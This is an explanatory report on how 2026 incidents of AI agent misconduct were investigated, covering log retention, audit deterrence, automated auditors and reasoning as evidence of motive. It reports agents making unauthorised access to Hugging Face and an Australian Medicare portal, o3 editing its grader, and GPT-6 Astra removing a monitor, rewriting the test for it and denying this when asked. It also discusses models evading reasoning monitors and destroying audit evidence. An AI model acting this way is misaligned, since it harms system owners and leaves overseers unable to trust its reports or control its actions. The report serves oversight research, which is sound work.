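OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and halted the evaluations. The next day it linked its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had already disclosed. It shut down the main model on 23 July but overlooked one little-used copy, which ran until 29 July. To stop a model completely, staff need a reliable record of where every copy is running.

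### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of old logs after the Hugging Face incident uncovered other breaches. In June, one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the incidents involving Australian government websites happened during its internal training and evaluation, and apologises for them and for its response.

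Emails and messages released to the Australian parliament give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
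| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. It sent the report to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. A better monitor could have shortened the first delay, but the later delays came from how people handled the information.

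A log nobody reads cannot prevent harm, but it can still be very useful later. The Australian government's systems had not detected the agent's access to the health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so its discovery depended on OpenAI's stored records. If an agent is still active, its logs become less useful each day they go unread. An agent that repeats a harmful act once a week will have done it eight times by day 54, while a company that reads its logs daily could stop it after the first.

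The records also have to be kept until someone examines them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI described this review on 6 October. If it had kept its logs for only six months, the basic minimum under the EU's AI Act, it would by then have had none from before April.

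OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. The strength of that finding depends on whether the transcript captured everything the agent did. The portal's logs could provide an independent check if they recorded the relevant requests and the agency still has them.

Reading logs can also deter misconduct, but less effectively if the agent can destroy the evidence. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, in Market Business News, summarises an economic model of this problem by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule, auditors check 10% of its work, and it loses 20 if they find a violation. The expected penalty is 2, so the agent does better by obeying. If it can spend 0.1 to destroy the evidence 80% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 and breaking the rule is worth 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. Auditing 30% of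 its work would make obeying the better choice again, but no amount of auditing would deter an agent that could always destroy the evidence at that cost.

Gans and Holden's model also covers impossible tasks. An agent that gets credit only for finishing has nothing to lose by cheating on a task it cannot finish honestly. Giving it some credit for stopping and reporting the problem changes that incentive. The model is theoretical and does not measure how real agents respond, but many of the July agents were in the situation it describes.

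### How often automated auditors are right

An automated auditor is an AI model that reads finished logs and flags misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five on METR's MALT dataset, which contains human-labelled transcripts of agents attempting software and research tasks. Two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, came from METR's original test, and the other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were newer. They also used a second dataset of risky behaviour in work for real users.

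The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real cases, because researchers had typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

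OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. These figures are second-hand, and the ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common misconduct is, so it is not a fixed property of an auditor. An auditor that caught 98% of misconduct and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records would produce this ratio if about one record in 30 contained misconduct.

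Misconduct is often much rarer than that. Suppose 100 records in a million are bad, and an auditor detects 98% of the bad records and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad records | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, people would spend about 1,680 hours checking them, or 17 hours for each real case. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

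Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where people must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. A researcher who knows an auditor's error rates can subtract the expected false alarms from the total number of flags. This works well when misconduct is common, but poorly when it is rare. In the example, where 100 of the million records are bad, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of the assumed 1% would add about 1,000 flags and raise the estimate from 100 to over 1,100. If 100,000 records were bad, the same error would change the estimate by less than 1%.

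In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) applied an automated auditor to about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The auditor used a detailed rubric to check for two kinds of misconduct: overstating success, and weakening review or monitoring without permission. It rated a case severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as a destructive action that was hard to reverse.

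| Source of sessions | Severe weakening of monitoring | Severe overstatement of success |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The low rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that the auditor rarely flags harmless sessions as severe. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, each of those two groups would have had about 37 such flags, and both had far fewer. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the severe cases in the public dataset, unless harmless sessions there look more suspicious than Transluce's. The comparison does not show how much misconduct the auditor missed, since an auditor that overlooked most of it could produce the same low rates.

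### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

METR concluded, largely from the agents' written reasoning, that the agents wanted to understand the scorer. That reasoning is worth taking seriously because many agents wrote similar things before acting, and their actions matched what they wrote. They also discussed cheating openly, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning.

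Investigators can sometimes confirm an agent's reasoning by checking the files it changed. In one case Hall and Thompson describe, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its program. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the official scorer would now accept every submission. The edited function shows what the model did, and the reasoning makes it very unlikely that the edit was an accident.

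A model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives, which is a reason not to rely on it, and the problem may be growing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found it better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects that these monitors already have little value where they matter most, or soon will. He accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could, for now, catch some attempts at sabotage.

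An admission of misconduct is stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. Suppose half of a set of suspicious actions are deliberate violations and half are accidents. Suppose also that agents write down a plan for the violation in 60% of the deliberate cases, and that similar text appears in 1% of the accidental ones. Finding a plan then raises the chance that an action was deliberate from 50% to 98% (0.6/0.61), and finding none lowers it to 29%. If agents wrote down the plan in only 10% of deliberate cases, finding one would still raise the chance to 91%, but finding none would lower it only to 48%.

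An agent's later account of its work deserves even less trust. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, on 6 October 2026 GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a program it was changing at OpenAI. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. In its logged reasoning, the agent had treated the assignment as permission to remove the monitor, although another agent had told it not to disable the monitor even temporarily. OpenAI has no satisfactory explanation for such behaviour.

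People who review an agent's code usually receive the agent's explanation along with it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI that reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intent. The researchers identified this risk by applying safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company, and did not measure how often reviewers go wrong. As a precaution, reviewers could examine the changes before they read the explanation.

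Investigators can test an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstances and running the agent again. Suppose Astra removes the monitor in 40 of 100 runs with the original assignment. If adding an explicit instruction to keep the monitor reduces that to two in 100, a misunderstanding is a plausible explanation. If the number falls only to 38, a misunderstanding was probably not the cause.

Investigators need a working copy of a model to query it. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it left METR with only what the agents had already written.
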